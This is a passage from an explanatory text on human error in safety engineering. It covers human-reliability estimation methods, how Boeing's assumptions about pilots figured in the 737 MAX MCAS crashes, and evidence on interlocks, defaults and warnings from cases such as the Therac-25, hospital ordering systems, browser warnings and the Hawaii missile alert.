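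Even with more data, estimates will still depend on the analyst's judgement. In the Halden study, two teams used the same method, SPAR-H, which starts from a failure probability of 0.01 for a task that needs diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action. One team treated most of the tasks as simple actions, citing the guidance. For the loss of water, the other team read the same guidance and included diagnosis every time, so the two teams' starting figures differed by a factor of ten before either had considered any of the conditions.

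The NRC's IDHEAS method combines features of older methods. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, divide a human action into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. The analyst works out which of these could fail and which of 20 influencing factors apply, and software calculates the probability of failure from the data. The method separately calculates the chance that the crew does everything right but runs out of time.

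That second calculation works like the earlier one for load and strength. Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and has 20 minutes available, with a standard deviation of 3. The average gap is 8 minutes and its standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If both times follow the bell curve, the crew runs out of time when the gap is 1.6 standard deviations below average, a chance of 0.055. If the chance of a thinking or acting error is 0.01, the total is:

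1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.055) ≈ 0.064

Five more minutes would cut the failure probability to about 0.015, while even a perfect display would leave it at 0.055. HEART combines shortage of time with the other factors, so it would not show this difference as clearly.

It is too early to say whether IDHEAS makes analysts agree. In January 2025 an NRC working group that had tried it recommended improvements to the method and its guidance. In November 2025 the agency asked for comments on its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (2025). To assess dependence under IDHEAS, analysts ask how one failure changes the situation for the next action, a question most teams in the Halden study missed.

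### Decisions and rates

A deeper objection is that a decision does not have a failure rate in the way a valve does. In the relief-valve task, no crew failed when the indicator was correct and every crew failed when it was false, so an average of 50% would describe neither situation. The crews who saw "closed" made a mistake in the sense used earlier, a sensible response to wrong information. More careful crews would probably have made it too.

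Defenders can reply that the analyst should assign a probability to the uncertain event, which here is the indicator being false. If the indicator is false in one such emergency out of 50, and crews nearly always fail when it is, the overall failure rate is at least about 0.02. Almost all of that comes from the indicator, so the remedy is a sensor that measures the valve's real position. This seems right, but it depends on the analyst thinking of the false indicator. In the Halden study, teams that wrote out stories of how a crew might fail understood the difficulties better than teams that worked down a list of factors, but their probabilities were not reliably closer to the data because they had no good way to turn a story into a number.

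An analyst who leaves operators out of the calculation is in effect assuming that they always succeed or always fail. Assuming they always fail is safe, and ONR does so for the first half-hour after a reactor fault, but designers cannot always do this because they cannot automate everything.

How much the errors matter depends on how the estimate is used. If the nominal rate in the HEART example were really 0.0003, every probability in the table of changes would be ten times smaller and their order would stay the same. Someone choosing between an earlier alarm and more training would lose little by using the wrong rate. But a company claiming that its tank will overflow only once in 10,000 years needs the probabilities themselves to be right. If its operators fail to answer the alarm half the time instead of the assumed one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in 2,000 years.

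## Relying on pilots as a safeguard: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, like chemical companies, count on operators to stop some faults from becoming accidents. If a manufacturer can show that pilots will notice a fault and can deal with it without too much work, US aviation guidance lets its safety analysis treat their response as certain instead of estimating how often they will fail. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this assumption helped to justify a system that one faulty sensor could activate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

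### How a pilot's response changes the class of a failure

Certification engineers classify each possible failure by its effects, and this classification limits how often the failure is allowed to happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the current scale.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
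| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That gave a total limit of one in 10 million, which they later divided equally among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

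If a fault pushes an aeroplane's nose down and nobody intervenes, the aeroplane dives into the ground, so the failure is classed as catastrophic. If the pilots notice and correct it, their workload rises for a few minutes and the failure is only major. Assuming that the pilots will correct the fault therefore allows it to happen 10,000 times as often. It also removes the ban on single failures, so the manufacturer can build the system around one sensor.

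If a fault occurred as often as the "major" class allows, fewer than one crew in 10,000 would have to fail to handle it for the crash rate to stay below one in a billion. For skilled actions, Boring gives a range of one failure in 100 to one in 1,000, and that is for people who are not startled.

The FAA now warns in its circular that crew action should not replace proper system design. Boeing worked under the 1988 edition, which also let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, provided the warnings and controls minimized crew errors.

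### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

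MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully up. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them. When the reading passed a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, with no limit on repeats. A pilot who responded naturally to a false activation by trimming the nose back up therefore set off the next one.

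Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and raised the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Company pilots assessed the change in a simulator, and Boeing left the hazard class unchanged.

### Boeing's assumptions about the crew

Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the analysis rested on four assumptions:

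1. Pilots will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots will act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
4. Trained crews will follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and flight-test guidance. The memorised procedure in this case was for a runaway stabiliser. Pilots flip two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

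To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement. It told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of the cause.

That approach would be reasonable for a faulty trim motor, which might produce no other symptoms. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupts the speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers alerts that the two sides disagree. The simulator pilots faced none of this. The fault that made the pilots necessary also made them less reliable. The solvent tank had the same flaw, because one stuck sensor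 both caused the overfilling and silenced the alarm.

The "major" rating also depended on pilots responding quickly. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Ordinary pilots may well be slower than test pilots. In a small study that the Flight Safety Foundation reported on in 2023, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed, one of the problems that a false angle-of-attack reading causes.

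### Three crews with the same fault

Three crews are known to have faced a false activation in service, and the flight recorders show what they did.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
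| Use of the thumb switch | Countered several movements | Countered more than 20, the last few only partly | Partly countered the first and fully countered the second |
| Use of the cut-out switches | Off, on, then off for the rest of the flight | Never | Off after the second movement, apparently on again about 32 seconds before impact |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 dead | 157 dead |

The stick shaker went off at take-off on all three flights, well before MCAS activated. On 28 October the crew countered several movements before noticing that the aeroplane was trimming itself. The captain switched off the trim motor, then switched it back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He switched it off again and the crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. They worked through three checklists and had help from a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

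After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed, altitude and control-feel alerts. The Indonesian investigators found that he had not reported the stick shaker or the use of the cut-out switches. The next day's crew flew the same aircraft without knowing that the switches had saved the previous crew.

That crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then raised them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times. The captain countered each movement while the first officer looked for the right checklist. Near the end the captain handed over control, and the first officer's corrections were too short to offset the nose-down movements.

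The Ethiopian crew recognised the problem, discussed the cut-out switches and used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. But the captain had not fully undone the nose-down trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aeroplane level. The switches had cut power to the stabiliser motor, so they had to turn the trim wheel by hand. This gets harder as speed increases, and the engines were still near take-off power. The crew appear to have switched the motor back on to use electric trim, and made two very short inputs. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aeroplane dived.

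As Boeing had assumed, all of these crews re-trimmed. Boeing had also expected them to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, but the movement they met stopped after ten seconds or whenever a pilot pressed the switch. It could therefore look like a problem that the pilot had just solved.

### The dispute over the pilots

In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. It left judgment of the pilots to investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

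The Indonesian final report, published the following month, listed contributing factors that included the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and the absence of MCAS from the manuals. It also listed a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's own performance, which showed weaknesses already seen in training. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019), then the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate that the Indonesians had repeated all seven of the NTSB's recommendations and added 25 more, to seven organisations.

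The Ethiopian final report of December 2022 gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a part, but it also blamed inadequate management by the crew and poor preparation by the airline, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB published its comments itself after the Ethiopian report left them out. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management" under the existing procedures would have let the crew recover.

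The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, likewise considered crew performance "insufficiently addressed", especially before MCAS first activated. According to FlightGlobal, it criticised the pilots for barely communicating, not discussing what was happening and leaving the thrust high. The checklist for unreliable airspeed called for them to disconnect the automatic throttle and set a fixed power, which would have made the trim wheel easier to turn.

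All the parties had some interest in the outcome. The airline belongs to the Ethiopian state, and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. France had less obvious reason to defend Boeing, so the BEA's agreement with the NTSB carries some weight, and the criticisms of the crew are probably correct.

The safety analysis assumed that ordinary crews would respond correctly almost every time. One success in three flights is poor support for that assumption, though three flights are far too few to give a rate. The Ethiopian case is more damaging to the assumption because pilots had been warned. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a false reading and told crews to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. Ethiopian regulators, like others, made airlines pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require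 formal training. A note in the FAA's order said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the control forces before cutting out the motor. A crew would have had to remember that note and the order of the steps while the stick was shaking and the nose was dropping.

### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had changed MCAS in three ways:

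- The software now compares both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column alone.

Boeing also ensured that the alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX, and the FAA required simulator training. A single bad sensor can no longer cause MCAS to push the nose down, so the crew's response to that fault matters much less. If MCAS activates wrongly for another reason, pilots have more time because they can fly level without first working out the cause. But a bad sensor can still trigger a false stick shaker warning and false speed readings.

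In December 2022, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from a deadline for more modern alerting systems, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker. Boeing also has to fit both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the FAA certifying the MAX 10.

### Rules on assumed pilot responses

The NTSB's seven recommendations went further than the MAX. It asked the FAA to:

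- make manufacturers of all US-certified airliners recheck their assumptions about pilots against every alert a fault could trigger, and encourage foreign regulators to consider the same;
- develop methods for testing such assumptions, and write them into its rules and guidance;
- set standards for systems that tell pilots which action comes first, and require airliners to have them.

Congress addressed part of this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law ordered an expert review of the pilot responses that the FAA and manufacturers rely on, including response times when a fault triggers several conflicting warnings. Reviewers also had to consider differences in pilots' competence and training around the world. The law also changed how the FAA supervises manufacturers. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias,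 2021) notes that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to the manufacturers' employees.

Progress on testing assumptions about crew behaviour was slow. In May 2023, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, from the aircraft makers' trade association GAMA, said that no guidance explained how to validate these assumptions in a hazard assessment. The European regulator had issued a memorandum on the subject in 2022, which ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* describes as a structured validation method.

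In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety and replaced the 1988 circular. The rule is mostly about hidden faults, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from the MAX report. The new circular does more. A manufacturer that relies on pilots should now:

- verify that the aeroplane will actually give the warning;
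- verify that pilots will recognise it;
- verify that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time;
- consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

Boeing's simulator tests would probably not have met this standard, because they left out most of what the pilots would have had to recognise. But the circular lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will take the corrective action if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. It says estimating the probability of crew error is "not currently considered feasible".

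The disagreements between analysts in the Halden study give the FAA some reason for caution about estimating how often pilots will fail. But the FAA made such an estimate itself after the Lion Air crash. According to the House committee, FAA staff assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to cope with a false activation, and calculated that an unmodified MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The same rough estimate, made before certification, would have shown that one sensor was not enough.

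A manufacturer could also show how much its hazard classification depends on the crew's response, without claiming to know the error rate. If a failure is major when pilots respond in four seconds and catastrophic when they take ten, the designer has reason to add a second sensor however quickly the average pilot responds.

Industry groups have since filled some of the gaps. GAMA published a method for predicting flight-crew errors in December 2024. A year later, its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) explained how to choose representative pilots for human factors tests, which should make it harder for a company to rely only on its own test pilots. Manufacturers do not have to follow either document.

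## Preventing errors with interlocks, defaults and warnings

Designers can try to prevent errors rather than depend on the operator to respond quickly and correctly. They have three broad ways to do this, and aircraft makers have tried all of them on the landing-gear lever. The first is to make the error impossible. On a Boeing 737, a lock stops the lever from moving up while the aircraft is on the ground. This is a forcing function, and engineers also call it an interlock because it depends on the state of the machine. The second is to make the error less likely, as the wartime mechanics did when they put a rubber tyre on the lever. The third is to ask pilots to take care, through training, placards, warnings and prompts to confirm.

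Safety guidance usually ranks interlocks, defaults and warnings in that order. ISO 12100, for example, tells machine designers to remove hazards by design if they can, then put guards around what remains, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the rest. The reasoning is that an interlock works as well on a tired pilot as on a rested one, while a warning works only on someone who is paying attention. The ranking is a good guide to slips and lapses, where the operator wants the same outcome as the designer, but a poorer guide to mistakes and violations.

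### Parts that do not fit

The Japanese industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo called such methods poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing. In 1961 he visited a factory where workers assembled a small switch with two buttons, each with a spring underneath. Now and then a worker left out a spring. Managers told people to be more careful, which helped for a while. Shingo instead had the workers take two springs from the box and put them in a dish before starting each switch. Workers could still forget to insert a spring, but they would see it left in the dish while they could still fix the switch. By Shingo's account, the missing springs stopped.

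Hospitals use a stricter version for gas cylinders. On an anaesthetic machine, the bracket that holds an oxygen cylinder has two pins that fit holes in the cylinder's valve, and the pins for nitrous oxide are in different positions. An anaesthetist who picks up the wrong cylinder can't attach it, unless the pins are damaged or someone has stacked extra washers in the joint. A fitting that matches can still deliver the wrong gas, though. In 2016 two newborn babies at Bankstown-Lidcombe Hospital in Sydney received nitrous oxide from an oxygen outlet because installers had connected the wrong pipe behind the wall. One baby died and the other suffered brain damage.

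Tubing has been harder to fix. For decades feeding tubes, drips and many other devices shared one small connector, the Luer, so a nurse could attach liquid food to an intravenous line, which can kill the patient. Newer international standards specify a different connector for each use. There are few good before-and-after figures for these changes, because misconnections are rare, hospitals report them voluntarily and nobody counts the correct connections.

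Laboratories do count their specimens, so they have better data on a related error, attaching the wrong patient's name to a sample. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* describes a hospital that tightened its rules on which specimens the laboratory would accept, then introduced barcode identification. Between 2005 and 2014, identification errors fell from 1,023 to 58 a year, and the error rate fell from 0.0511% of specimens to 0.0015%. The study had no comparison hospital, and other things may have improved over ten years, but a 34-fold drop in the error rate is too large to dismiss.

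### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by the Canadian company AECL, could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Earlier models had hardware circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented a dangerous beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to do this.

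*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two of the overdoses, which happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. This was an ordinary slip, since most treatments used X-rays, and she corrected it within seconds. But the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. This left some parts set for electrons and others for X-rays. The screen showed "beam ready", and she started the treatment.

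The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation available was a sheet that listed this as a "dose input 2" error. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, and classed the stop as a minor pause. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, and operators could press "P" to continue up to five times before they had to reset it. She pressed "P". The patient, who was trying to get off the table after the first shock, received a second shock. Later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

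The older Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25, but its independent protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on when the bug occurred, so no patient was in danger. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug. Few accidents allow such a direct comparison of a bug's effects with and without a hardware barrier.

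The barrier had also hidden the bug, because the fuses blew harmlessly and users had no urgent reason to look for the cause. The software's record on the Therac-20 was therefore no evidence that it would be safe by itself. AECL trusted its own analysis too much. After an overdose in 1985, it modified the Therac-25 and reported that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, cited this figure to explain why they had not suspected an overdose in a patient with unexplained burns.

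AECL announced a hardware remedy in February 1987. According to Leveson and Turner, the new circuit detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software was doing. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive. Such a backup may fail for the same reason as the system it protects.

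### Testing the ranking on hospital orders

A doctor who has several patients' records open can easily order a drug for the wrong one. Doctors place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but the remaining errors may come to about 600,000 a year in the United States. Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, compared two remedies in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. To find errors, they looked for orders that someone cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. Of the 223 such cases they checked, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders.

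One group of clinicians had to click to confirm the patient's displayed name, sex and age. Another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports that clicking cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and typing cut them by 41%. The researchers had estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009. At that rate, clicking would prevent about 840 errors a year and typing about 2,150.

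The forcing function therefore did much better than the prompt, as expected from the ranking, but about 3,100 errors would remain. It works only if the doctor compares what they type with the patient they have in mind, and a busy doctor may copy the details from the top of the wrong record. The effect seems to hold outside the trial. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reported that near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks after a similar requirement was introduced, though it had no comparison group.

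Photographs are in the middle of the ranking, but they may work as well as a method from the top, and they don't block anyone. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.56 million orders, doctors made significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record showed the patient's face, and it took them no extra time. At a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of the cancel-and-reorder pattern when the record had a photo. Neither study assigned photos at random, and patients with photos may differ from those without, so the similarity between 40% and 41% is partly luck.

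A 2016 US safety guide recommended another constraint, that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain why the new edition drops this advice. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce errors, and clinicians worked around it by borrowing colleagues' log-ins or giving orders aloud. The ranking compares only how firmly each method blocks an action, and opening a second record was the wrong action to block.

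### Defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. In 2016 Patel and colleagues reported that the University of Pennsylvania's health system had set its prescribing software to order the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. Generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. A well-chosen default can therefore be nearly as effective as a forcing function without stopping anyone who has a reason to choose differently.

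People also keep bad defaults. When Firefox users clicked through a security warning in 2013, the browser by default remembered their decision and stopped warning them about that site's certificate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland* that a fifth of these users switched the option off, and took this as a sign that people think about warnings. That seems fair, but the other four-fifths accepted a permanent exception. AECL made a riskier choice when it let Therac-25 operators fill in treatment settings by pressing the return key repeatedly, which saved typing but made it easier to accept a value without reading it.

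### Warnings that people ignore

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors override most of these warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about two million outpatient prescriptions, which produced 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of the alerts, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

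Warnings can also cause alert fatigue, in which people stop reading them because so few matter. Suppose a doctor sees 50 alerts a day and only one is important. Spending ten seconds on each takes more than eight minutes a day. As with alarms in control rooms, the easiest remedy is usually to have fewer of them.

Akhawe and Felt measured how users responded to over 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in May and June 2013. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, although some computer security experts had concluded that users ignore every warning. Users continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings that a supposedly secure connection might not be private, and 70% of Chrome's warnings about the same problem. Laboratory studies had often found worse behaviour, partly because many participants felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish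 the task.

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2014), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning and tested it on users of early versions of the browser. They replaced the technical wording with plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They gave one group the new text in the old layout to separate the effects of wording and layout.

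| Text | Layout | Share who heeded the warning | Number in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not explain the change. But people did not understand the new warning much better. On a survey question with two possible answers, where guessing would have scored 50%, 49% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, against 38% with the old text.

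The new warning page worked more like a default with a small obstacle in front of the alternative. That is good if the warning is usually right, but if it is usually wrong, the page pushes people away from safe sites. The researchers could not tell how many of the warnings reflected real attacks. When Chrome or Firefox detects an attack with certainty, it blocks the page with no way to continue, which seems the right use of a forcing function.

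Google has since extended the approach. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now requires a user's permission by default before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. In Google's tests before the change, the median user saw the new warning less than once a week, far fewer warnings than a hospital doctor gets at work.

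### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The state's governor at first said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, and the software's design made that explanation plausible. According to the state's investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the test alert and the real alert were in the same drop-down menu. The officer on duty chose the real one and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

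A better prompt might have caught this error if it had been a slip. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, told the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that the prompt was "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" for both tests and real alerts. The agency had practised the missile checklist 26 times, so officers could easily have got into the habit of clicking "yes". Oliveira recommended a prompt telling officers that they were about to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert".

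But the officer probably meant to send a real alert. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill", which were not in the approved script. The officer reported hearing only those words. The FCC's final report concluded that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Someone who believes this will click "yes" on any prompt, and a clearer prompt would only confirm that they had chosen correctly.

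The evidence for that belief is the officer's written statement. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said in January that staff could not fully judge the claim, though he noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". Oliveira adds that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. This evidence fits a mistake better than a slip, though not perfectly.

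Everyone else in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew that the warning was not real. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, therefore told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. This is right for that morning, but a second officer would not have helped if the recording had left that word out and misled them all. THERP's analysts face the same problem of dependence when one person checks another. A second approval also takes time when a missile is really coming, but a delay of a few seconds is reasonable to avoid a false alarm on this scale. Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. It had no prepared way to correct a false alert at the time, so the official correction took 38 minutes.

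### When people want to get past the barrier

A forcing function is hardest to make work when the operator disagrees with it. From August 1973 US regulators required new cars to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that observers at 138 sites saw belts on 59% of drivers in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light, but that over time many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. In a later survey reported by Automotive Fleet, only 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts.

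Drivers also complained to Congress. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reports that the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Congress then barred regulators from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. Carmakers instead had to fit a reminder that lasted four to eight seconds. It made no difference in a test with rental cars, where 13.1% of drivers wore belts with it and 12.8% without it.

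The interlock failed because going without a belt was usually a deliberate violation, not a lapse. Many drivers found belts uncomfortable or even thought them dangerous, and each time they started the engine they had another reason to get rid of the device. State laws and police enforcement eventually did more to raise belt use. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, and 69% in the others. Interlocks may still work for people who wear belts some of the time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested a gearshift interlock on 32 drivers who admitted to sometimes going without a belt, and The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that it could improve belt use. However, volunteers in a borrowed car have little reason to disconnect the device, and in the 1970s rental-car drivers also accepted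 interlocks more readily than owners did.

A more serious objection is that a constraint may stop an expert from doing the right thing in an emergency. Airliners have interlocks that prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it can be deadly. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people on board died. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, tilted slightly to one side for an expected crosswind. One main wheel touched down about nine seconds before the other. Until the second touched, the aircraft's logic treated it as still flying and blocked reverse thrust and the wing panels that help it slow down. It ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The crew had also landed fast and far down the runway, but they were right to select reverse thrust.

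Designers often add a guarded override, which lets an operator get past the barrier by taking a separate, deliberate action. The 737's landing gear lever has a trigger that releases its lock, in case a faulty sensor keeps the lever locked down after take-off. A pilot who grabs the wrong lever is unlikely to squeeze the trigger too, so the lock still protects against that slip. Some hospitals restrict access to sensitive records but let a doctor open one in an emergency after entering a reason, and later check who did so. Chrome's security warnings use a milder guard, hiding the link to proceed under "Advanced". The Therac-25's "P" key was an unguarded override, since operators pressed it to resume treatment after both trivial and serious pauses.

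An override is the wrong solution where the operator may be mistaken and misuse would be catastrophic. A trigger that allowed reverse thrust in the air could have helped at Warsaw, but a pilot who wrongly believed that the aircraft had landed would squeeze it too. The better remedy is to improve how the system detects the ground. Where designers provide an override, they can count how often people use it. If doctors override a particular drug alert almost every time, and reviewers agree with them, the hospital should delete the alert so that doctors have fewer prompts to click through before they reach an important one.

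## Limiting the harm after an error on the road

Some errors will get past every interlock, default and warning, so designers also need forgiving design, which reduces the harm from each error or accident, as the thermocouple on a gas stove does. Its effect is fairly easy to compare on the roads with that of prevention, which reduces the number of errors or accidents, because police forces record deaths and injuries as well as crashes.

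A driver who misses a red light at a crossroads can hit the side of another car at full speed. Failing to give way at a roundabout is much the same error, but the driver has already slowed for the curve and usually hits the other car at a shallow angle, so the people in both cars are far more likely to avoid serious injury.

*Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017) combines 44 studies of junctions that became roundabouts. Fatal crashes fell by about 65% and injury crashes by about 40%, but the effect on crashes that only damaged vehicles was unclear. Some roundabouts have more crashes than the junctions they replaced. *Safety effects of roundabout conversions in Carmel, Indiana, the Roundabout City* (2022) compares converted junctions with similar unconverted ones. According to Streetsblog USA (2022), injury crashes at Carmel's multi-lane roundabouts fell by 15% although total crashes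 rose slightly, so judging them by total crashes alone would miss the reduction in injuries. Roundabouts can also reduce both kinds of crash. Trafitec's *Rundkoersler sikkerhed og cyklister* (2023), a Danish review, reports that injury crashes fell by 60% and damage-only crashes by 25%.

Cyclists may not share the safety benefit of roundabouts. When authorities in Flanders replaced junctions with roundabouts, injury crashes involving cyclists rose by 27%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by more than 40%. The layout probably matters a lot. Trafitec found that the safest arrangement was a separate cycle path near the roundabout where cyclists give way to cars, and the least safe was a cycle lane along the outer edge of the circle.

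### From correcting drivers to changing roads

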